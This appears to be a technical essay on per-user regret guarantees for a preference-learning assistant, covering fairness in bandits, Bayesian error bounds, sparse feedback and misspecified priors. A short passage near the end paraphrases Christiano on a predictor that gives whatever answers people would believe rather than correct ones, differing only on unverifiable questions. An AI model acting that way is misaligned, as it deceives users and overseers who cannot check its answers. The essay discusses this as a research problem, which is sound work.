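*Price of Fairness in Bandits* determines how much of this extra regret is unavoidable. With q = −p, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible regret is of order √(d/T) for q between 0 and 1, and √(d^q/T) for larger q. Mild protection of the worst-off therefore does not raise the order of regret, but strong protection raises it sharply. With 10 drugs and q = 5, regret is 100 times as high as for the ordinary average, and a trial would need 10,000 times as many patients to bring it down to the same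 level.

The objection is therefore correct for strict protection in bandit problems. Our assistant doesn't have to make mistakes to learn, so it can protect users by asking more questions instead.

### Who pays for the learning

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, ask which groups incur the regret when a system has to try inferior options. In their simplest example, group A can use options 1 and 2, and group B can use options 1 and 3. Options 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. The system doesn't know that option 1 is bad, so it has to try it on somebody. Each trial adds 0.5 to the total regret if it is run on group A and 0.7 if it is run on group B. To minimise total regret, the system should run practically all the trials on A. Group B then benefits from what the system learns and incurs almost no regret.

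Baek and Farias prove that this happens generally when groups share a fixed set of options. Under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run, regret for the group whose best option is worth least grows as fast as if that group had learned alone. This undermines the lottery defence of total regret, because the burden falls predictably on the group that is already worst off.

Their fair policy maximises the product of the groups' gains over learning alone. If any group gains nothing, the product is zero, so the policy has to give every group something whenever that is possible. They applied it to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose differs up to tenfold between patients, using data on 5,700 people. With patients grouped by race, the results were as follows:

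| Regret | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
| Lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Fair division | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

When the system minimises the total, groups A and B avoid more than 90% of their regret and group C avoids less than 10%. Fair division cuts C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1%. Group B takes on most of the added regret. Its regret more than quadruples but is still far lower than it would be on its own. When Baek and Farias grouped the patients by age instead, fairness reduced the total gain from sharing data by 6.1%, compared with 0.8% for race.

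The loss isn't always so small. In randomly generated problems, the median loss was between 1.5% and 7.3% of the total gain, but in problems with a deliberately lopsided structure it was between 33% and 52%. The warfarin figures are also limits of regret divided by the logarithm of the number of patients as that number grows, so they don't measure regret over the first hundred patients. A simulation of the two-group example is more reassuring on this point, since fair division raised total regret by 4.7% after 3,000 steps.

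More data can also make a group worse off. Raghavan and colleagues imagine a navigation service that routes drivers over two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Most of the minority can use only the bottom one, and 5% of the minority can use either. An optimistic algorithm sends these flexible drivers over the bridge it has less data on, which is the bottom one when the majority is present. If the top bridge is slightly better, the minority's regret grows like √T with the majority present and stays constant without it. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence reduces the minority's regret. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the minority's outcomes with and without the majority.

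Each driver loses little, though, because the bridges differ in value by only 1/√T. With a million trips, a driver who takes the wrong bridge loses 0.001. The result is about group regret, which can come from small losses repeated across many people. Baek and Farias add that the harm depends on choosing the gap between the bridges to fit the number of trips. If the gap is fixed and the number of trips grows, the harm becomes negligible relative to the logarithm of the number of trips.

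Raghavan and colleagues also consider exploration from a single user's point of view. When a system gives someone an option that looks inferior, it does so only to benefit future users. A *greedy* algorithm, which always picks what currently looks best, avoids this but can get stuck on a bad option. They show that the greedy algorithm does nearly as well as any other when the situations it encounters vary enough at random, because it then learns about the alternatives without deliberate exploration. Under these conditions, the harm to minorities from the majority's presence also essentially disappears.

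### When the mistakes fall on the decisions that matter

Losses can also be concentrated in some of one user's decisions. In the Arbital article on online guarantees, Christiano describes a predictor that does at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out. Suppose it is much better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it gets the detail right, it can later give a completely wrong answer to an important question and still meet the guarantee.

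For example, suppose there are 1,000 trivial questions and 10 important ones. A human gets 900 of the trivial questions and all the important ones right, for a score of 910. The predictor gets every trivial question right and every important one wrong, for a score of 1,000. Its regret against the human is −90, so it satisfies any ordinary regret bound despite failing every important question. Christiano calls this behavior very unnatural for a predictor.

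One response is to give important questions more weight. If a trivial question is worth 0.01 and an important one is worth 1, the human scores 19 and the predictor 10, so the predictor's regret of 9 reflects the failure. But somebody has to know how important each question is, and with 100,000 trivial questions the predictor again scores higher than the human.

Christiano's remedy is to add *elaborations* on the predictor to the comparison class, such as any strategy a human could carry out while consulting it. A human who used the predictor for trivial questions and their own judgment for important ones would score 1,010 in the unweighted example, which gives the predictor a regret of 10. A bound below 10 against this class therefore rules out the predictor's behaviour. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying, to say the least". Awkwardly, the benchmark depends on the system being judged,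 so two systems with the same regret may have met very different standards.

His dissertation mentions earlier work that suggests a more direct approach. The learner receives a list of weightings over the decisions and must have low regret under each one. For instance, a designer could include a weighting that counts only medical questions, much as a group bound counts only the users in H. This works if the designer can say in advance which questions matter.

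Our assistant can't earn points in Christiano's sense, because the best strategy for each user is right every time. But any positive bound allows mistakes. If a user's regret is at most 5, all five mistakes may fall on the requests that the user cares about most. To rule out even one such mistake, the bound would have to be lower than the regret from that mistake, and an assistant that has to guess on the first request can't guarantee such a bound.

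## What Bayesian updating guarantees when every answer is seen

A bound on each user's regret is easiest to obtain when the assistant hears back after every decision. Suppose q = 1 instead of 0.01, so that after each request the user tells the assistant which of the two kinds of answer would have been better. Suppose also that the true hypothesis is on the assistant's list. Under these favourable conditions, Bayes' rule gives guarantees that hold after any number of answers, and their size depends mainly on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

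### The log-loss bound

A system's *log loss* on a user's answer is ln(1/P), where P is the probability the system gave that answer beforehand. The loss is 0 if P was 100%, 0.69 if P was 50%, and 4.6 if P was 1%. The log losses on a series of answers add up to the log loss on the whole series, because the probability of the series is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones.

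A Bayesian system predicts with a *mixture*, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their prior weights. Let the true hypothesis h* have prior weight w. For any series of answers x, the mixture's probability Q(x) is at least w × P(x | h*), the same inequality that makes a Bayesian's predictions merge with the truth, because h* alone contributes that much to the average. Taking logarithms gives

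ln(1/Q(x)) ≤ ln(1/P(x | h*)) + ln(1/w)

So the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of the true hypothesis by more than ln(1/w), however long the series is. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is 6.93 nats, or 10 bits. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) derives convergence from the bound, since the excess loss would grow without limit if the predictions stayed wrong forever.

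### Counting wrong choices

Users care more about the assistant's wrong choices than about its log loss. If users always answer truthfully, the assistant can use a *weighted majority vote*, choosing the kind of answer predicted by the hypotheses with the larger total weight. The user's reply then rules out every hypothesis that predicted a different one.

Whenever the assistant is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight are wrong too, so at most half survives. After e errors, the surviving weight is at most 2^(−e). The true hypothesis always survives, so w ≤ 2^(−e), which means that

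e ≤ log₂(1/w)

The user loses at most 1 from each error, so this also bounds regret. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves the version with equal weights. The result also follows from the log-loss bound. When the mixture makes an error, it has given the right answer a probability of at most ½, so its log loss is at least one bit.

With 1,024 equally weighted utilities, the limit is 10 errors. The assistant can lower the expected number to at most 6.93 by choosing each kind of answer with its posterior probability, as Hutter's bound for noise-free answers implies. No method can do much better in general. If there are ten kinds of request, and the 1,024 utilities are all the combinations of "short" and "detailed", an answer about one kind of request gives no information about the others. Any assistant then makes an average of five errors per user, and a vote without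 randomness makes ten errors for at least one user.

The bound also covers a choice between six teaching styles if the student names the best one each time. If the student only says that the chosen style was not the best, an error may remove as little as a sixth of the weight. The limit then rises from 10 errors to 38, which rules out nothing for a student with 24 questions.

### Users who make mistakes

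The halving argument fails if the user misclicks even once, because the misclick permanently rules out the true hypothesis. The hypotheses can instead allow for mistakes, for example by giving each answer a 0.95 probability of being right. A misclick then lowers the true hypothesis's weight without eliminating it. If a user misclicks once in 20 answers, the true hypothesis has a total log loss of 5.7 bits. With 1,024 hypotheses, the mixture's log loss is at most 15.7 bits, so it predicts at most 15 answers wrongly.

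Another remedy is to halve a hypothesis's weight each time it predicts wrongly, which requires no assumed error rate. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) shows that each time the vote is then wrong, at most three quarters of the total weight remains. For the same user, this gives a bound of 26 wrong predictions, which is vacuous.

Hutter also has a bound for noise of any kind. Let L be the expected number of answers that an assistant would predict wrongly if it knew the true hypothesis, and L′ the number for the Bayesian assistant. Then

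√L′ − √L ≤ √(2 ln(1/w))

If L = 2 over 20 requests, L′ is at most 6.7 with two equally weighted hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses the limit is 26, which is again vacuous. The limit becomes useful over longer periods. If L = 200 over 2,000 requests, L′ is at most 319 with 1,024 hypotheses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user's expected regret is at most 1.04(L′ − L) when β = 4 and 2.2(L′ − L) when β = 1.

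Noisy answers rarely push the posterior probability of the truth far below its prior probability. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows that 1 divided by this posterior probability is a martingale. The posterior probability therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior value.

### From one user to a million

Suppose again that users answer truthfully. If the assistant treats each user separately, with a uniform prior over M = 1,024 utilities, no user suffers more than 10 errors. This per-user regret bound is informative for anyone who makes more than 10 requests. But the assistant learns nothing from one user that helps another, and a million users could suffer 10 million errors in total.

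Now let the users fall into m = 16 types. The assistant knows how many types there are, but not what each type wants or who belongs to it. A hypothesis must then specify a utility for every type, which allows M^m possibilities, and a type for every user, which allows m^N. This is a *hierarchical* prior, which describes the population first and then each user within it. If all the combinations have equal weight, the halving argument gives

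total errors ≤ log₂(M^m × m^N) = m log₂ M + N log₂ m

The first term is the errors made while learning what each type of user wants, 160 in total across a million people. The second is the errors made while learning which type each user belongs to, 4 million in total, or 4 per user. Adding users makes the first term negligible per person but does not reduce the 4 errors per user in the second.

In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) prove that the same split holds far more generally. In their bounds on the average log loss per answer, the term for learning what users share is divided by the total number of answers from all users, while the term for learning what is particular to one user is divided by the number of answers from that user. Their lower bounds have the same two terms, so answers from a large population cannot make up for a lack of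 answers from the individual.

### Users with rare tastes

The bound for types limits only the total. The assistant can also make a promise to each individual if it serves users one after another, as the tutor does with its students. Let p be the probability it gives to a user's true utility when that user arrives, after learning from everyone before. During the session, only this user's answers come in, so the halving argument applies with p in place of w. The user suffers at most log₂(1/p) errors:

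| Probability of the user's utility on arrival | Maximum errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.0625 (1 in 16) | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 19 |

The bound allows a user whose taste is one in a million to get the wrong kind of answer on 19 of 20 requests.

Learning what is common can therefore weaken the guarantee for unusual people. Suppose that 99% of users are spread evenly over 16 utilities and the remaining 10,000 people over the other 1,008, and that the assistant's prior matches these shares. Compared with a uniform prior, the average limit falls from 10 errors to 4.1, but the limit for the 10,000 rises from 10 to 16. (A closer count gives 13, because four errors are enough to rule out all the common utilities when none of the rare ones drops out.)

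The designer can limit this harm by reserving some of the prior for unusual users. If half the prior is always spread uniformly over all 1,024 utilities, no user faces more than 11 errors. The limit for users with common tastes rises from 4 errors to 5.

Puech and colleagues include a similar reserve in their tutor. After n students, at least 20/(20 + n) of the prior remains on a broad component meant for students unlike any seen so far. With truthful answers and a finite list of utilities, this reserve would raise the limit on an unusual student's errors by about 4 after 350 students and by almost 16 after a million. A reserve that shrinks like this therefore eventually stops protecting people who make only 20 requests.

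### Bayesian regret

The average of 4.1 errors in the last example is a bound on *Bayesian regret*, the expected regret averaged over the prior:

Bayesian regret = sum over h of prior(h) × (expected regret if h is true)

A per-user bound must hold for the worst h on the list, whereas Bayesian regret may be small even if some users with low prior weight do very badly. If the prior matches the population, Bayesian regret is the average regret per user. If an assistant is certain that everyone wants short answers, its Bayesian regret is zero even though a user who wants detailed ones loses 20.

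Bayesian regret is a standard measure for *Thompson sampling*, which draws a hypothesis from the posterior at each decision and acts as if it were true. Most analyses concern bandit problems, where the learner gets feedback only on the option it chose. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over k decisions with d options is at most 14√(dk) under any prior. Under some priors, no algorithm can get below √(dk)/20. With two options, the upper bound is vacuous until k exceeds 392.

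*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound with a smaller constant, √(k d ln d / 2). For 20 decisions between two options, this bound is 3.7.

A Bayesian bound limits the sum of regrets weighted by the prior, and no single term can exceed that sum, so dividing the bound by the prior weight of one user's hypothesis gives a guarantee for that user. For a user with prior weight 0.01, this turns a bound of 3.7 into 372. If the same user truthfully says which option was better every time, the bound is 6. For two options and two hypotheses, Liu and Li improve on the bound from division by showing that regret is at most of order √(k/p). They also prove that the regret of Thompson sampling reaches this order on some problems.

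In their example, option B succeeds half the time, and option A is either slightly better or slightly worse than B. If the prior makes A probably worse, Thompson sampling mostly chooses B, and B's results reveal nothing about A. With full answers, the user would correct the assistant whichever option it chose.

According to *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018), any set of hypotheses has a prior whose predictions have a log loss within about 8 log n of the best achievable after n answers, whichever hypothesis is true. After 20 answers, however, that margin is about 35 bits (8 log₂ 20), which is more than the 20 bits a system would lose in total by giving every answer a 50% chance.

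### When the prior is wrong

If the system sees every answer and the answers are truthful, it makes at most log₂(1/p) errors for a user whose true preferences have prior probability p, even if p is far too low. In bandit problems, a bad prior also affects what the system observes.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that knowing a prior gives the truth a small positive weight, or a "grain of truth", is uninformative over short periods, though people often assume it makes the prior good enough. They give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new user leaves.

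*Total variation* (TV) measures the error in a prior. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and the assumed prior give to any event. At each decision, the wrong prior changes the probabilities of Thompson sampling's choices by at most 2 × TV on average. Over k decisions, the chance that it changes any choice is therefore at most 2k × TV. A change can increase the user's loss by at most k, so the expected loss from using the wrong prior is at most 2k² × TV.

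For k = 20, the bound is 800 × TV, so TV must be below 0.00125 to keep the expected loss below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the loss can reach about a quarter of the bound when there are many more options than decisions. The bound applies to the average loss over users drawn from the true prior, so someone with a rare taste may lose much more.

The system can learn the prior from earlier users. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for one common family of priors, the number of users needed grows like d² ln(d/δ)/TV², where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With two options, δ = 0.05 and TV = 0.00125, this expression is more than nine million, which must then be multiplied by a constant that depends on the true prior.

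Cai and colleagues measure the error by Kullback–Leibler divergence instead and get a penalty that grows only in proportion to k. If the options are independent and the divergence is 0.02 for each of two options, the wrong prior adds at most 2.8 to expected regret over 20 decisions. But the penalty per decision does not always shrink, because a system that wrongly dismisses an option collects no data that could correct the mistake. They give an example in which regret per decision stays constant.

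This appears to contradict older results in which Thompson sampling recovers from any prior that gives every possibility some weight. Cai and colleagues explain that the older results fix one problem and let the number of decisions grow, while the pessimistic results allow a different, harder problem for each number of decisions. The pessimistic results are more relevant to a user with 20 requests.

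A broader prior reduces the risk of dismissing a good option but increases regret at the start. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) bounds the regret of Thompson sampling when utilities are linear in d features. The bound includes an initial loss equivalent to roughly d very bad decisions. The tutor of Puech and colleagues uses seven features, so a loss of that size would take up about seven of a student's 24 questions.

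The tutor experiments also show that a learned prior can hurt. Puech and colleagues tested two versions of Thompson sampling that learn the average preferences of earlier students. On one group of new students, both removed 23% of the avoidable regret of a tutor that picks styles at random, while a method that learned about each student separately removed 30%. They suspect that the learned priors pulled estimates of these students' preferences towards an average that fit them poorly. On two groups with more varied students, one of the versions beat separate learning by about 10 percentage points. Puech and colleagues' own method uses a learned prior only while it predicts earlier students' choices better than separate learning does. This is a sensible precaution, but they offer no guarantee against harm.

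### When the truth is missing

A prior can also leave out the truth. Suppose our assistant considers only "always short" and "always detailed", but a user wants short replies to factual questions and detailed ones about code. After one truthful answer about each kind of question, both hypotheses are ruled out, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero.

Allowing for mistakes avoids this breakdown. The log-loss bound then still holds relative to any hypothesis on the list, because its derivation doesn't assume that h* is true. But if the user makes 10 requests of each kind, the best hypothesis on the list is wrong on 10 of the 20, so a learner can come close to matching it and still predict poorly.

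Low log loss doesn't even ensure that the assistant's choices are nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a case where the best hypothesis is wrong 20% of the time and Bayesian prediction is wrong nearly 36% of the time, however much data it has. They also prove that when the best hypothesis has that error rate, Bayesian prediction's long-run error rate can't exceed 72%.

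Their construction includes one good hypothesis and infinitely many bad ones. The bad ones are always right on easy cases and do little better than chance on hard ones. With so many of them, some will have been right every time so far by luck, and the prior gives these enough weight to overtake the good one. On the next hard case, they again do little better than chance. Bayesian updating counts their lucky record as evidence of accuracy because it assumes that a hypothesis has the same error rate on every case. A model in which users answer every question correctly with probability 0.95 makes the same kind of assumption.

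*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the effects of a wrong model as still poorly understood for Thompson sampling, where the system's choices also determine what it sees.

In Grünwald and Langford's construction, worse hypotheses outperform the best one by luck. With a finite list of hypotheses, this eventually stops, but 20 answers may be too few. Suppose the best of 1,024 hypotheses mispredicts 4 of a user's 20 answers, and each of the others is wrong 36% of the time. On average, about 37 of the others will have a better record than the best hypothesis after the 20 answers.

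## Why the Bayesian guarantee fails a user who is rarely asked

When a user answers truthfully after every decision, a Bayesian assistant makes at most log₂(1/p) errors for that user, where p is the probability it assigned to the user's true utility when the user arrived. Our assistant gets a reply after only one decision in a hundred. Even if everything else stays as favourable, with the true hypothesis on the list and users correctly reporting which kind of answer would have been better, this lower query rate makes the guarantee worthless to someone with 20 requests. The derivation and the calculations for our assistant are our own and need little beyond the halving argument.

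### From reported errors to all errors

Bayes' rule changes the assistant's beliefs about a user only when that user answers a question. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe a system that imitates a person it can consult. The system computes its posterior by multiplying the prior by the probabilities of the actions the person chose, skipping every step on which the system acted alone.

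If the assistant makes an error and then asks about it, at least half of the surviving weight disappears. If it makes an error and doesn't ask, the weights stay as they were, and it will make the same error next time. The halving argument therefore limits only the errors that a query follows:

errors followed by a query ≤ log₂(1/p)

In the running example, a random draw with probability q decides whether a query follows, whatever the assistant chose and whether or not it was right. On average, then, a query follows a fraction q of all errors, and dividing by q gives

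expected errors ≤ log₂(1/p) / q

With q = 0.01, each error that teaches the assistant something comes with an average of 99 that teach it nothing.

This is a genuine per-user bound, and it holds after any number of decisions. But a user who makes k decisions can't suffer more than k errors anyway, so the bound is vacuous unless log₂(1/p)/q is less than k. Rearranged, the condition is

kq > log₂(1/p)

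The left side is the number of questions the user can expect to answer. The right side is the number of halvings it takes to get from the prior to the user's true utility. For a user with 20 requests, the figures are as follows:

| Probability of the user's utility on arrival | Bound on expected errors at q = 0.01 | Query rate at which the bound falls to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 16 | 400 | 20% |
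| 1 in 1,024 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,993 | 99.7% |

Even at the rates in the last column, the bound is only just tight enough to be informative. To lower the bound to 5 errors, the assistant would have to ask four times as often, which is possible only in the first two rows.

The bound is vacuous, but a more careful proof could not improve it. Suppose the two types are equally common and the assistant gives short answers until a user tells it otherwise. A user who wants detailed answers and stays indefinitely will get 100 short ones on average, exactly as many wrong answers as the bound allows.

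The Google developers don't meet the condition either. They averaged half a rating each, so their kq was roughly 0.5, which is too low even for two equally likely hypotheses. The ratings were also concentrated among fewer developers than chance would predict. Nam and colleagues report that they came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the 372 developers never rated anything. If the same number of ratings had been spread randomly across turns, about 58% of developers would have given none.

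The condition does not depend on the number of users, N. In the earlier example with 16 types, dividing by q raises the limit on total errors from 160 plus 4 million to 16,000 plus 400 million. That limit allows about 400 errors per user when only 20 are possible, and adding users does not change the 400.

### The running example in numbers

The probability that our assistant never queries a given user is 0.99²⁰, or 0.818. Because it asks only after a decision, it always makes the first one without an answer, and the expected number of decisions it makes before hearing anything is

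1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹ = 18.2

If the two types are equally common, the assistant is wrong on half of these, so a user's expected regret is 9.1. Guessing blindly on all 20 requests would give an expected regret of 10, so querying and updating prevent only 0.9 wrong answers per user on average.

Meanwhile, the assistant has answers from about 182,000 users, enough to estimate the share of each type with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage point, but the next user's expected regret is still 9.1.

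Now suppose 90% of users want short answers and 10% want detailed ones. Until a user replies, the assistant has to choose how often to give a detailed answer:

| Policy until the first reply | Expected regret, majority user | Expected regret, minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short (acting on the posterior) | 0 | 18.2 | 1.82 |
| Detailed with probability 0.1 (Thompson sampling) | 1.8 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
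| Short or detailed with equal probability | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

An assistant that knew nothing about the population might start with the last row. As answers come in from other users, it learns the 90/10 split and moves to the first row. Average regret falls by 80%, but the minority's regret doubles. The assistant's beliefs are accurate throughout, since a user who hasn't replied has a 90% probability of wanting short answers. Those beliefs lead it to give 100,000 people almost nothing but wrong answers.

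Replacing Bayesian updating with another method wouldn't help, because the problem is a lack of information about the user. Before a user's first reply, and without other information about them, any method must treat the two types alike. Whatever mixture of short and detailed answers it gives, the error probabilities for the two types add up to 1 at each decision. The two expected regrets therefore add up to at least 18.2, and no method can guarantee both types less than 9.1. Liu and Li find something similar in bandit problems. EXP4, a standard non-Bayesian algorithm that can also start from a prior, has a worst-case regret bound that depends on the prior weight of the truth in the same way as Thompson sampling's, up to logarithmic factors.

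### The prior weight of the truth

The 1/q bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/p because the assistant uses all its hypotheses to make predictions. Cohen and colleagues point out that the usual bound for a learner that follows its single most probable hypothesis is proportional to 1/p. Each error may rule out only that hypothesis, and the next most probable one may also be wrong. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the two bounds are of the order of 10 and 1,000 errors respectively, before dividing by q.

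The paper's system is more cautious than a vote. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to the person choosing that action, and it takes the action with that probability. It asks the person with the remaining probability. When the kept hypotheses disagree, the remainder is large, so the system usually asks.

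Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubes of its query probabilities, over its whole lifetime, is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the truth. Questions therefore become rare eventually, in an environment that may never reset and may respond to everything the system does. They also prove that the truth stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. This means that α has to be smaller than w, so the bound on querying grows at least like the fourth power of 1/w.

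With two actions and a prior weight w of 0.5 on the true hypothesis, accepting a 10% chance of discarding that hypothesis gives an α of 0.05 and a bound of 960,000 queries. The system could ask at each of its first 960,000 decisions without exceeding the bound. Unlike consistency, the theorem gives a numerical limit for the system's entire lifetime, but it guarantees nothing about a user's first 20 requests. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could reduce it.

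Some of the dependence is unavoidable for a system that must not make even one unreported error. A smaller version of a hard case from online discussion of the result shows why. A user has 20 requests. One hypothesis is that they want short answers every time, and 20 others each make an exception for one particular request. By asking about the third request, the assistant learns only whether the third exception is real. A majority vote among the hypotheses would make at most one error. But if that one error would be a disaster, the assistant has to ask about all 20 requests, so the number of questions grows with the number of hypotheses rather than with its logarithm, which here is only 4.4 (log₂ 21).

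Cohen and colleagues expect most priors to be more favorable. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight, so some questions at the start could make w quite large. In their toy example, the system takes over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses about their preferences. In 20 simulated runs, it asked the human agent an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

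That is a query rate of 1.5%, close to our assistant's 1%. But each client makes thousands of requests, and the 487 questions come to about 160 per client. A low rate is harmless when people stay long enough to answer many questions, which is why the condition depends on kq rather than q alone.

### When the questions peter out

Questions annoy people, so a designer may want the assistant to ask a user less and less often. Whether this is safe in the long run depends on whether the query probabilities have a finite sum. If they do, the user gets only finitely many questions, however long they stay, and may never get one unless some query has probability 1. If the assistant acts as if that user were a different type, its expected regret then grows in proportion to k.

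Here is what three schedules do to a user who wants detailed answers from an assistant that gives short ones until told otherwise:

| Query probability after decision t | Expected questions in 20 decisions | Expected regret, 20 decisions | Expected regret, 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.6 | 11.8 | 500,007 |

The last schedule never asks half of all users. Its probabilities add up to about 0.64, and a user who stays for a million requests can expect to lose half of them. It is the only one of the three schedules that fails the standard of posterior consistency. Yet for someone with 20 requests, it is much better than a constant rate of 1%, because it asks early. The middle schedule does well over both periods, since its probabilities also start high but have an infinite sum.

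A learner can keep receiving answers but stop gaining information from them. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who offers a price to one customer after another and sees whether each one buys. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, the probability of a sale at price x is 1.4 − 0.9x under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3x under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a probability of 0.5, so the customer's decision reveals nothing about which curve is correct.

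The seller updates by Bayes' rule and always charges the price with the highest expected profit. That price is exactly 1 when the second curve has probability 2/3. If the seller starts at 1/2 and the second curve is the true one, the probability it assigns to that curve rises towards 2/3 but never exceeds it. If the first curve is true, that probability still has a 50% chance of converging to 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that beliefs converge under every pricing policy, so convergence is no evidence that a system's beliefs are right. They also prove that when beliefs settle short of the truth, the loss grows linearly unless the uninformative price is also the best one. In their simulation, after 500 customers the seller had lost about as much profit as ideal pricing would earn from 27.

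The remedy is to try another price whenever the belief gets close to 2/3. With well-chosen settings, the loss over 2,000 customers is then only about 4 customers' worth, and it stays below a constant however many customers arrive. A cruder remedy is to rule out prices near 1. Ruling out prices within 0.20 of 1, instead of within 0.05, cuts the loss over 10,000 customers from 39.6 to 6.9 but raises the loss over the first 10 from 0.6 to 0.8. So a policy that is much better in the long run can be slightly worse for anyone who leaves early.

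*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes the same kind of failure when learning proceeds in episodes. If there is a constant probability that the episodes' policies stop considering the better of two options, Bayesian regret grows linearly with time. Bayesian regret is averaged over the prior, so even the average user does badly here.

### When the questions are not random

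We could divide by q because the draw did not depend on whether the assistant was right. Real feedback usually does. The bound therefore depends on the probability of feedback on decisions where the assistant errs. If this probability is at least e, the bound is log₂(1/p)/e, whatever the overall query rate.

Selective feedback can work in the user's favour. Suppose users complain about 10% of wrong answers and never comment on right ones. For two equally common user types, the bound falls from 100 errors to 10. If the assistant starts with short answers, a user who wants detailed ones can expect 8.8 wrong answers out of 20 instead of 18.2. The developers' messages to the coding assistant give some reason for hope, since they contained far more negative signals than positive ones.

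However, e can also be zero. Suppose a user makes 20 requests, half of them factual questions and half about code. The assistant has two hypotheses. Under the first, with prior weight 0.8, the user wants short answers to everything. Under the second, with prior weight 0.2, they want short answers to factual questions and detailed ones about code. The assistant asks for feedback after every factual question, because the answers are quick to judge, and never after a request about code.

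Both hypotheses predict every reply the assistant will see, so their odds stay at the initial 4 to 1 and the assistant keeps giving short answers about code. If the second hypothesis is true, the user loses 10, even though they answered 10 questions. The condition kq > log₂(1/p) appears to hold easily, since log₂ 5 is 2.3. Random queries at the same overall rate would have kept expected errors below 5. The assistant's perfect record on factual questions is not evidence against the mistake, because none of those questions could have exposed it.

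Christiano describes the same difficulty in the Arbital article on online guarantees. Someone trains a predictor on questions people can answer, in order to use it on questions they can't. Many models fit the training data equally well. One may give correct answers and another whatever answers people would believe, and these differ only on the questions that nobody can check. Christiano is sceptical of proposals that rely on the learner picking the right model, and notes that if you can test for a behaviour, you can also train for it, at least a bit. This is encouraging for our assistant, because users can judge an answer about code well if asked.

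People also differ in how willing they are to answer. Suppose 10% of users reply after one in ten decisions and the other 90% never reply. The overall reply rate is still 1%, but 91% of users give no answer in 20 requests, compared with 82% when everyone replies at the same rate. With equally common types and random guessing, expected regret is 4.4 for the users who sometimes reply and 10 for the rest.

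Users who are willing to answer may not be typical, so their preferences may be a poor guide to what a rarely asked user wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group, and that they may do so mainly when an answer is notably good or bad. It therefore advises against comparing rates in the rated conversations with rates in general traffic.

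How much this matters depends on the share of missing answers. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, discusses an HIV survey of 787 people in which 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 results were missing. If the missing results resemble the others, 6.9% of the sample has HIV. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 6.6%, if all the missing results are negative, to 11.2%, if all are positive. In our example with willing and unwilling users, about 88,000 of the million users reply. If 60% of those who reply want short answers, the share among all users could be anywhere from 5% to 96%. Having ten times as many users would not narrow this range.

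The prior determines the beliefs within such a range. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which the data determine only the region of possible values. In Gustafson's example, if the prior treats every share of positives among the missing results as equally likely, so does the posterior, whatever the data.

Bayesian updating can even appear to learn something that can't be learned from the data. Gustafson gives equal prior weight to two models of the HIV survey, one that assumes results go missing at random and one that doesn't. The posterior probability of the first is 79%. But that assumption can't be tested without the missing results. The shift depends only on how many results are missing, not on what the others show, and it comes from what the two priors happened to imply about that number. A designer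 who sees an assistant become more confident that silent users resemble talkative ones should check whether the data had any bearing on the question.

Users who get bad answers may also leave before anyone asks them. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, and doesn't establish that bad answers caused them to leave. If they did, the users who got the most bad answers would have the fewest chances to report them.

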